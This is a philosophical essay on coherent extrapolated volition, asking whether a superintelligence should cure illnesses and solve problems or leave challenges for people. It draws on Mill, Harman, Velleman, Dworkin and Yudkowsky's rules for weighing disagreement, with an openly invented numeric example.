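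Some writers would also limit what an ideal self can authorize. Suppose that Marta would be happiest if she believed that no machine could match her violins, and her ideal self wanted the machine to lie about it. A machine that followed her extrapolated volition might do so. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) rejects this, because it treats honesty as a requirement that even extrapolated wishes cannot override. Under that requirement, if Marta asked whether the machine was holding back, it would have to tell her.

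### Judges who have known both

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) offers a simpler test. If almost everyone who has experienced two pleasures decidedly prefers one of them, that one is better. Mill uses the same test for pains, since only people who have felt two pains can say which is worse.

The test works well for illness. Most people with Crohn's disease, including Marta, have been both sick and healthy, and it is safe to assume that nearly all of them prefer health. But nobody has yet lived for long beside a machine that can do everything, so nobody is a competent judge of how that affects a person's love of challenge. The closest are people who have had both demanding work and a long, secure retirement, and they disagree with one another.

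Mill knew that some people experience what he calls the higher pleasures and then settle for the lower. He explains that the capacity for nobler feelings dies if people don't use it, so these people can no longer enjoy both. This may be true of some of them. But a defender of restraint could use the same explanation to disqualify everyone who prefers ease, and a critic could say that people who have worked hard all their lives can no longer enjoy rest. Mill's test, which relies on the preferences of people who can enjoy both, is useful only if we can tell who those people are without looking at what they prefer.

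Mill also ignores preferences that come from a feeling of moral obligation, because he is only comparing pleasures, while CEV includes them. Marta's concern for other patients would not count in Mill's test, but it could easily determine what she would want a superintelligence to do.

People's judgments also depend on their state of mind. The economist George Loewenstein coined the term *hot-cold empathy gap* for people's difficulty in imagining a different bodily or emotional state. People who feel calm underestimate how much pain, hunger or craving will affect them, and people in pain have trouble imagining that they will ever care about much else. In a study published in 1984, Jay Christensen-Szalanski asked women about anesthesia before, during and after childbirth. A month before the birth and in early labor, they tended to prefer to avoid it. During active labor they tended to want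 it, and a month after the birth they again tended to prefer to avoid it.

Recent experience closes the gap only briefly. In a 2011 study, Loran Nordgren, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Loewenstein asked people how painful it would be to be kept in the cold. People who had an arm in ice water as they answered expected more pain than people who had an arm in warm water. Those who had taken their arm out of the ice water ten minutes earlier answered much like the warm-water group.

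Memory can even make people choose more pain. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 people hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people did this and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly less cold. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, apparently because it ended better.

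An ideal adviser is supposed to remember everything vividly, but if she is healthy and calm when she advises, she may resemble the women a month after giving birth. She might say that Marta's bad weeks were not so terrible and taught her a lot. It would be better to have Marta describe the pain while she is in it, but leave the decision about her workshop for another time.

### Being glad afterward

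Suppose Marta started carving wood at 22, during a long hospital stay, and would have become an accountant if someone had cured her at 21. She now loves her work and is glad nobody cured her. Someone who thinks a superintelligence should hold back some of its help might take this as evidence that people would, on reflection, be glad it left them some hardships.

Elizabeth Harman explains what is wrong with this argument in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). In one of her examples, parents could give their deaf baby hearing. If they don't, the child may still have a good life, and they will love him as he is and be glad of their choice. Harman accepts that their gladness could be reasonable, but denies that it shows they chose rightly, because people become attached to the lives and people they actually have. Marta can be glad of her life in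 the same way, even though it would have been monstrous for a doctor to withhold a cure in the hope of producing a violin maker.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) tries to build later approval into an AI system. It measures a quantity

*D*(*τ*; *θ*_T),

where *τ* is the course a person's life has taken and *θ*_T stands for the person's preferences at a later time *T*. The quantity is high if the person would then prefer some readily available change to what happened, and low if they stand by it. An AI should act so that people will stand by the results. The paper accepts that the answer depends on when *T* is. Marta might condemn a decision in the middle of a bad week and approve of it ten years later.

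Harman's argument suggests a further problem, that both choices could pass this test. If the machine withholds the cure, Marta may make peace with her illness and stand by her life. If it cures her, she will probably stand by that life too. Yudkowsky's story of the two boxes is different because Fred would be satisfied with the diamond and disappointed with the empty box. Being glad afterward is useful evidence when people whose lives went differently agree about which outcome was better. A cured Marta would hardly wish for her cramps back, and a Marta who had stayed ill for twenty years might well wish she had been cured, even if she loved her violins.

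### Wishes with suspicious causes

Some people think that we love challenge only because we couldn't avoid it. For most of history, people had to struggle, so it would have been comforting to believe that struggle was good for them. Psychologists call a similar effect *effort justification*. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills invited college women to join a discussion group about sex. Some first had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, which was very embarrassing at the time. All of them then heard a recording of the group, which the researchers had made as boring as possible. The women who had read the obscene material aloud found the discussion more interesting than the others did.

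If people value hardship for this reason, they might stop valuing it once they understood why they did. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* (2006) to check for a related bias, an irrational preference for how things already are. In the test, people who think it would be bad to reduce something consider whether it would also be bad to increase it. If they think it would, they need to explain why the present amount happens to be about right.

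Someone who thinks that Marta's illness is good for her character should therefore say whether a second illness would improve it further. If it wouldn't, one illness would have to be exactly the right number, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The difficulty of making her violins is easier to defend by this test. She could buy machine-cut parts but prefers to cut her own, so she has already chosen to make the work harder. She can also explain why she wouldn't want to change the difficulty much, since she would get nowhere if the work were much harder and be bored if it were much easier.

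The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tried something similar with the *experience machine*, Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Most people say they would not plug in, which suggests that they care about really doing things. In a study published in 2010, De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46 percent chose to stay. If people cared only about reality, nearly all of them should have left. Some of the reluctance to let a machine take over may therefore be reluctance to change, but not all of it, because 54 percent were willing to give up the only life they knew.

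A wish for endless rest is similarly doubtful when it comes from exhaustion, as it does for the man who works 14 hours a day. In a bad week, Marta wants to lie down and never do anything again, but when she is well, she is back at her bench by seven. The two debunking arguments might seem to cancel out.

These arguments don't weaken Marta's wish for a cure, because the pain of her cramps both causes the wish and is a good reason for it. In Aronson and Mills's experiment, by contrast, embarrassment raised the women's opinion of the discussion even though it had nothing to do with how interesting the discussion was. The arguments also do little to weaken Marta's wish to make violins. They mainly count against the beliefs that she needs her illness and that she never wants to work again.

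CEV requires that people's wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which would let Marta make use of this. The machine would first ask which of her desires she wants it to take into account. She could leave out what she wished for at three in the morning during a bad week. But if she were ashamed of being lazy, she might also leave out a sensible wish for a holiday.

An exchange on an online forum suggests how unstable such wishes can be, even without illness. One writer said they couldn't enjoy life without being useful, having influence and competing with other people. They thought a future where AI gradually took over every human skill would in many ways be worse than dying suddenly. Someone then quoted the same writer from a couple of years earlier, when they had planned to have a superintelligence alter their brain so that they never felt bored, and had considered themselves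 lucky not to insist on changing the universe instead. They had also criticized Yudkowsky for writing as if nobody could care about inner experience for its own sake.

The later wish is not necessarily the wiser one. The writer may have realized what it would be like to be useless, or may have become more frightened as AI improved. Another participant asked how much of the writer's happiness came from winning competitions, and whether the losers would feel the same. Either way, someone who thinks a great deal about the subject changed sides within a few years, so anyone's present answer about boredom and usefulness is weak evidence of what they would want after a thousand years.

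### Whether reflection makes people agree

CEV acts only where extrapolated wishes agree, so it matters whether reflection would bring people's wishes closer together. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by the research group Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill doubt that most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to pursue it. If there are no moral facts independent of what people value, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. If there are such facts, they may be so strange that people who discovered them wouldn't care about them. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade.

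They ask whether people would agree on something close to the best possible future, which is a very demanding standard. People could disagree forever about what that future is and still agree that nobody should have Crohn's disease.

Professional philosophers have thought about such questions for longer than most people. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 77 percent said they would not enter the experience machine and 13 percent said they would, while 45 percent said they would choose immortality and 41 percent said they would not. Both questions concern what people would want if their ordinary limits disappeared, but long reflection seems to have produced far more agreement on the first. Even the agreement about the machine may partly reflect what sort of people become philosophers, rather than the effect of reflection.

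Training doesn't stop the order of questions from affecting moral judgments, either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2015 that philosophers' answers to moral dilemmas depended on which dilemma they had read first, even among experts and even when the researchers asked them to reflect carefully. If the order of two short dilemmas can affect a judgment, the order of ten years in a workshop and ten years in a garden could matter a great deal.

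Talking to other people sometimes has a larger effect than thinking alone. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought 523 American voters together for a long weekend of discussion in small, mixed groups, with briefing materials and experts to question. The share of Republicans who thought that undocumented immigrants should have to go home before applying to live in the United States legally fell from 79 percent to 40 percent. This is encouraging for CEV's clause about growing up together. But the participants shared a country and had balanced information and a moderator, and a superintelligence would have to decide whether to give the extrapolated people the same conditions.

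Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit, argues on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people disagree much less about their deeper values than their political quarrels suggest. In 2024, he and his colleagues Oliver Klingefjord and Ryan Lowe tested a method based on this idea with 500 Americans. A chatbot asked each person how an AI should respond to a difficult request, such as one from a girl considering an abortion, and then what they would pay attention to when making such a choice. Other participants judged whether someone who moved from one of the resulting values to another had become wiser. About 89 percent felt that the process represented them well, and about as many thought the result was fair even if it didn't rank their own value highest. But people can find a process fair without agreeing with its result, and their views on how an AI should advise one person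 may not carry over to what a machine should leave for everyone to do.

Language models can also help people work out what they want before anyone combines their answers. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) assumes that people often form preferences as they reflect. Its system asks a person to criticize examples of an AI's behavior and explain why, and a second model uses the conversation to predict what that person would think of new examples. In studies with 30 people, the predictions were 9 to 12 percent more accurate than those of a similar method without the reflection. This extrapolates a person's views only a very short way, but researchers can check the predictions against what the person then says.

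*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) proposes "AI Reflectors" that would take people's answers in their own words, let them revise those answers, and report both where they agree and where their differences are irreconcilable. This would suit Marta's case well, because patients and violin makers might all want the cure but never agree about the workshop, and a summary of only their common ground could hide that disagreement.

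Other researchers prefer not to look for a single destination. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint, and works with many groups that have different goals. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) goes further and rejects the idea that humanity shares a hidden goal that an AI must uncover. In its view, people instead have the detailed morality of their own culture. If that is right, Marta might reflect for a thousand years and become a wiser violin maker from her own town, while someone with different customs became wiser in another way.

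## When reflective wishes still differ

Suppose Marta reflects for a thousand years and still wants the superintelligence to leave hard problems for people, while an equally wise neighbor wants it to solve them all. CEV does not require everyone to agree before the superintelligence acts, so somebody has to decide how much agreement is enough.

### How CEV weighs disagreement

In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky calls agreement among extrapolated wishes *coherence*. It depends on how strong and settled people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so 10 percent of humanity could block 60 percent whose wishes are weaker and less settled. Opposition reduces coherence less when it is muddled, but he thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it.

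The machine's *influence* is what it does on the basis of this agreement. His rule that preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about is a matter of degree. People need less agreement to avoid a narrow range of futures than a wide one, and more agreement to steer into a narrow range than a wide one. If their wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

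These rules could help either side. In Arbital's example, hardly anyone will gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence can provide for everyone, so a small group of animal-rights activists who strongly oppose it should be able to stop it. Patients could be such a group if most other people care only mildly about who discovers cures. But people who want humankind to do its own research could also be such a group, and they could use the same rules to stop the superintelligence from helping.

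### An example with invented numbers

Yudkowsky gives no formula, so both the numbers here and the way of combining them are made up. Imagine 100 people who have reflected fully on whether a machine should publish a cure for hay fever or leave it to human researchers. Each group's weight is the number of people, times the strength of their wish (from 0 to 10), times its clarity (from 0 to 1):

| Wish on reflection | People | Strength | Clarity | Weight |
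|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the cure now | 60 | 5 | 0.8 | 240 |
| Leave it to human researchers | 20 | 8 | 0.5 | 80 |
| No preference | 20 | 0 | – | 0 |

Opposition counts double because opposing a proposal is meant to be easier than supporting it. With 240 in favor and 80 against, the proposal to publish the cure for hay fever scores 240 − (2 × 80) = 80. Suppose the machine needs a score of 50 to prevent a harm and 200 to steer the future. If curing hay fever counts as preventing a harm, the machine publishes the cure. If it counts as steering, the machine does not publish it, even though three times as many people want the cure as oppose it.

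If the 20 opponents resolved their confusion, their clarity would rise to 1 and their weight to 160. The score would then be 240 − 320 = −80, so a fifth of the people would block the cure under either description.

So far, the machine has needed agreement before it could publish. Suppose instead that everyone's wishes stay the same and only the default changes, so that the machine publishes cures unless people agree to stop it. With the original numbers, the proposal to withhold the cure scores 80 − (2 × 240) = −400, which is too low under either description, so the machine publishes the cure.

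These choices matter less when the disease is serious. If it were fatal and the 60 supporters wanted the cure with a strength of 9, their weight would be 432 and the score would be 272, which is enough even for steering. In this case the rules favor the claim that Scanlon would call urgent.

### Preventing, steering and doing nothing

Yudkowsky's test about ranges of futures does not settle how to classify the cure. The cure hardly steers people into a narrow range of futures, but it does not steer them away from one either, because nearly every future without the machine's help contains another twenty years of hay fever. A patient would naturally say that the machine was stopping a harm, but someone who wanted humans to run their own medicine could just as naturally say that it was taking over a whole field.

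Yudkowsky also wants a superintelligence to leave options open where humanity has not yet decided. If it holds back a cure for a fatal disease, humans keep the chance to discover one themselves, but the people who die in the meantime lose all their options.

Arbital has a more helpful pair of examples. If people cannot agree on pizza toppings, the machine should leave toppings alone. But if two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you should look for a kind they both like rather than leave them both thirsty. If there isn't one, you should bring a kind that one of them likes and the other doesn't mind, perhaps flipping a coin to decide who gets their choice. Doing nothing seems a sensible default for toppings because people can choose their own, but it seems less sensible for illness because most patients cannot make their own medicine.

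The choice of default also gives some people power over others. Arbital discusses Bostrom's idea of a parliament that negotiates on behalf of different views. In the original version, if the members fail to agree, one of them, picked at random, decides everything. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what happens if 1 percent of the members truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For an ordinary member, the lottery is worth

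0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1 percent could therefore demand everything in return for not insisting on the lottery. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this was reason enough to reject the random dictator as a fallback.

A mild version of the problem applies to people who want to keep challenges, even though they don't want to create hell. If the superintelligence does nothing until people agree, those who prefer that it do nothing can wait, while patients who want relief have to offer concessions.

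### Who decides how to count

Two days after writing these rules, Yudkowsky moved them out of the machine's initial design. He had come to distinguish the procedure for asking people what they want from the kind of world they might then choose, and he decided that the rules were part of that world. He worried that a design built on compromise would be almost impossible to change, because people would have to compromise even on how to stop compromising. He thought the initial design might still include the rules, provided they did not make it too hard to replace that design with a better one.

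People's extrapolated selves could decide how to count their disagreements, so the hay fever example describes only one system they might adopt for CEV. According to Arbital, people may find it easier to agree on a method than on an answer, though this is easier before anyone knows the answer. For example, two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can both trust experiments to settle it. Anybody who worked through the hay fever example would see that treating cures as steering favors restraint, so people would probably argue about the rule as fiercely as about the cure.

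### Letting each person choose

A simpler solution is to help only the people who ask. Marta could take the cure for Crohn's disease and decline the lessons in violin making, and her neighbor could accept both.

In *Do we have too much choice?*, philosopher Andreas Schmidt (2025) gives several reasons to value this kind of freedom. One is that people's preferences change more than they expect, so they have reason to keep their options open. Someone who wants to struggle at thirty may want to rest at sixty. Another is that people can learn from one another's experiments. If half of a town's violin makers accepted the machine's lessons, the other half could see whether the first half still enjoyed their work.

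Some commenters on Alicorn's post discuss fitting the rules to each person instead. Will_Sawin answers her complaint about artificial difficulty by suggesting, apparently as a joke, that she should have to complete a singing quest to "gain access to flutes". Another commenter objects that the best flute players might be bad singers. Will_Sawin replies that someone who only wants to play could get a flute at the start and earn everything else by playing it. He adds that the rules can be "adapted to individuals without being chosen by individuals".

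This would spare people the trouble of setting their own level of difficulty and the temptation to lower it. But if the machine misjudged someone, she would be stuck with rules she had never agreed to. Rules fitted to individuals also work badly when people do things together. If each runner in a race had a course of a different length, the winner would have little to be proud of. The stable rules that *31 Laws of Fun* recommends avoid this problem because they are the same for everyone.

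### The corridor beside the game

Even if everyone is free to refuse help, the offer itself may do some harm. In *Harmful Options* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a computer game in which side corridors lead past all the enemies and straight to the goal. A player who takes a corridor still gets every item and all the experience she would have earned by fighting. She may firmly refuse because taking it would deprive her of the game she paid for. But she can always see the corridor, and each time she shoots an alien she knows that she didn't need to. He also imagines a devil who makes someone miserable by offering to grant wishes, even though the victim never accepts.

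Two commenters describe real games like this. In *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, players can get around almost every obstacle through the ventilation system, which one commenter says undermines an otherwise well-designed game. The other plays *Skyrim* on a hard setting that players can change at any time, and feels tempted to lower it after every difficult battle, but still finds the hard setting more satisfying overall. The bypass seems to take something away from the challenge without ruining it.

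People could also make some kinds of help harder for themselves to get, though this would be a terrible idea for pain relief. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests that dangerous options should have correspondingly difficult locks, and tempting options could have them too. A novelist might tell the machine to refuse to help with her plot unless she had asked every day for a month. She could still get help eventually, but she would no longer have to resist it every time she got stuck on a sentence.

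*Harmful Options* starts from psychologist Barry Schwartz's claim that having more options can make people less happy. The evidence is disputed. One commenter links to research that found no significant effect, and Schmidt argues that neither the experiments nor broader social trends show that people in rich countries have too much choice. But the argument about the corridor does not depend on how many options people have, because a single easy way out could be enough to spoil a game.

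### The cashier and the dinner guest

Philosophers have described other ways in which having an option can make people worse off. Gerald Dworkin's *Is more choice better than less?* (1988) is the best-known discussion. In one example, the night cashier at a convenience store does not want to be able to open the safe. He is afraid that if he could, robbers would point a gun at him, and opening it would then be the sensible thing to do.

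David Velleman retells this example in *Against the Right to Die* (1992, since revised) and makes a similar argument about euthanasia. Even assuming that patients never misjudge whether they would be better off dead, he thinks that offering them the option of dying can harm them. Ordinarily, nobody expects a sick man to explain why he is still alive. Once he has the option of dying, his survival looks like his own decision, and the relatives who look after him may expect him to justify it. He might find this so hard to bear that dying becomes his best choice, even though he would have been better off without the option.

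Velleman gives the example of a dinner invitation. Before you receive it, you can simply be absent, but once you have it, you can stay away only by refusing.

Yudkowsky's corridor would spoil the game even for someone who played alone, because it would change how she sees her own effort. Dworkin's cashier and Velleman's patient are harmed by what other people do or expect. This second kind of harm may be the bigger problem for people who want challenge, because they will have to defend as a choice struggles that used to be unavoidable. If a machine can write any report in a second, an employee who likes writing her own will have to explain the delay to her boss. A man who refuses treatment for his bad back will have to tell his wife why she still has to carry the shopping.

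Asking people first may not help. Velleman observes that asking someone whether they would like an invitation is usually as awkward as inviting them. Similarly, if the superintelligence asks a mathematician whether she would like to see a proof of her conjecture, she learns that the conjecture is true. To avoid this, it would have to decide by itself whom to leave alone.

Options can also do good without being used. *An Institutional Right to Die Neither Coercive Nor Immoral*, a reply to Velleman, quotes Brittany Maynard, who had untreatable brain cancer and took steps toward ending her life under Oregon's assisted-dying law. She wrote that having the choice gave her "a sense of peace" at a time of fear and pain. Similarly, an available cure would reassure many healthy people who never end up needing it.

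### One person's challenge and another's cure

A mountaineer might enjoy a climb less if she knew that a machine could carry her to the top. That gives the machine a reason to keep out of her sight, but a very weak reason to refuse to rescue other climbers.

Velleman's argument does not support withholding a cure either. He accepts that people are entitled to refuse medical treatment, even though having this option to die may harm some of them in the way he describes. He thinks we have to tolerate such harms when people are entitled to an option. He is willing to weigh the harms of offering euthanasia only because he does not believe people have a moral right to end their lives. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks sick people have a strong claim to treatment should tolerate the fact that its availability will make some other people's struggles feel less meaningful.

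Schmidt makes a related distinction between valuing an option for what it does and valuing the extra choice. Someone who thinks that people in rich countries already have enough choice may still welcome a new drug for vertigo because it treats vertigo. A cure for Crohn's disease is likewise valuable for what it does, even if Marta would rather not have to think about one more option.

The reply is less convincing when nobody urgently needs the challenge removed, as when a machine offers to finish every novel people are writing.

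### Problems that people cannot divide

John Rawls argued that people choosing principles for their society would want the most extensive basic liberties compatible with the same liberties for everyone, since nobody has to use the liberties they get. *Dworkin on choice*, Green's (2012) notes for a university class, summarizes Dworkin's reply that everyone else gets these liberties too. Even if I decide not to pollute, I will still breathe my neighbors' smoke. Opt-in help from a superintelligence works well only if one person can accept it without taking away what another person wanted to keep.

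Pain is the easiest case because each person can decide for herself. One runner can take a painkiller while another puts up with sore knees. People can mostly decide about illness separately too, although somebody who refuses treatment for an infection may pass it on. Tedious work is harder to leave to individual choice. At home, one person can fold laundry by hand while her neighbor uses a machine. But a laundry owner who buys the machine will charge less, and a competitor who likes folding by hand may have to buy one too or close.

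Scientific discovery cannot be divided in this way. People who enjoy working things out could agree not to look at the machine's proofs, but they could no longer be the first to discover something. To leave them that chance, the machine would have to keep the answer from everyone, including people who needed it for something else.

Political self-rule is also shared. If most citizens vote to let a machine set taxes and write the laws, the rest cannot go on governing the country on their own. Smaller communities might help. *31 Laws of Fun* notes that our ancestors lived in bands of around 50 and had some real control over their band's politics, whereas almost nobody today knows the president personally. Some towns could govern themselves while others left everything to the machine. But the towns would still share rivers and borders, and children would grow up in a town they had not chosen.

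Other shared institutions raise the same problem. If one party to a lawsuit wants a human judge and the other wants a machine, at least one will be disappointed. A school can offer some pupils more help than others, but its exams mean little unless everyone takes them under similar conditions.

Opt-in help would therefore settle much of the dispute about pain, illness and chores, but leave most of the dispute about science and government unresolved. One commenter on *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* doubts that there is a single "us" whose problems a machine could solve, since what makes one person happy may be a problem for another. If the machine did nothing where people disagreed, they would go on governing themselves and looking for proofs, so advocates of restraint would get much of what they wanted without convincing anyone.

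Medicine is a difficult case because each patient can decide whether to take a drug, but people cannot decide separately whether humans or a machine should discover it.

### Starting with everyone or with each person

Even if people can decide so much separately, Yudkowsky argues that a machine should not start by extrapolating each person's wishes separately and giving everyone their own result. He calls the choice a "one-way hatch". If the machine starts with what humankind wants, humankind can tell it to follow each person's wishes separately from then on, but if it starts with separate individuals, none of them can rewrite the rules for everyone. Any mistake the programmers made about who counts as an individual, or how people may affect one another, would then last forever.

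His main example is infants. A six-month-old has no plan to become an adult, since that idea comes from the baby's genes and parents. A machine that followed only the baby's own extrapolated wishes might turn it into a very powerful infant. Similarly, someone with Alzheimer's disease might no longer have wishes complex enough to include being rescued. Opt-in help has the same problem, because a baby in pain can't opt in. Someone else has to want the baby treated, as nearly everyone presumably would.

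One objection is that a collective procedure allows coercion. Yudkowsky admits that if 80 percent of extrapolated humankind wanted one thing and 20 percent another, the majority might vote to take away the minority's say. Christian Rovner, whose questions he answers in the essay, finds this very uncomfortable. Rovner wants a minority to have power over themselves but not over everyone else, and says that libertarianism is about not imposing one's will on others. Yudkowsky replies that building libertarianism into the machine would impose it on humankind. He concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to allow for coercion, but he is not sure that it is.

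He offers two safeguards. One is a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the machine off, but could not change it. The other is a bill of rights, which he guesses humankind would adopt of its own accord. He refuses to write one himself because he expects that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

A collective procedure can lead to an individual one, but only if enough people want it to. Suppose 80 percent of people loved challenge and voted for a world where nobody could opt out of it. The other 20 percent could escape it only if the majority let them. The rule that lets a strong minority block a muddled majority might protect them, but Yudkowsky took that rule out of the initial design. A majority that loved comfort could also hand every remaining problem to the machine, over the protests of people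 who wanted to keep some.

A designer could add one narrow guarantee, that nobody may keep another person in severe pain against that person's will. Yudkowsky would object that the programmers had begun to decide for humankind. They would also have to define severe pain and decide who speaks for a baby. But even if he would get three out of ten rights wrong, this one is unlikely to be one of the mistakes.
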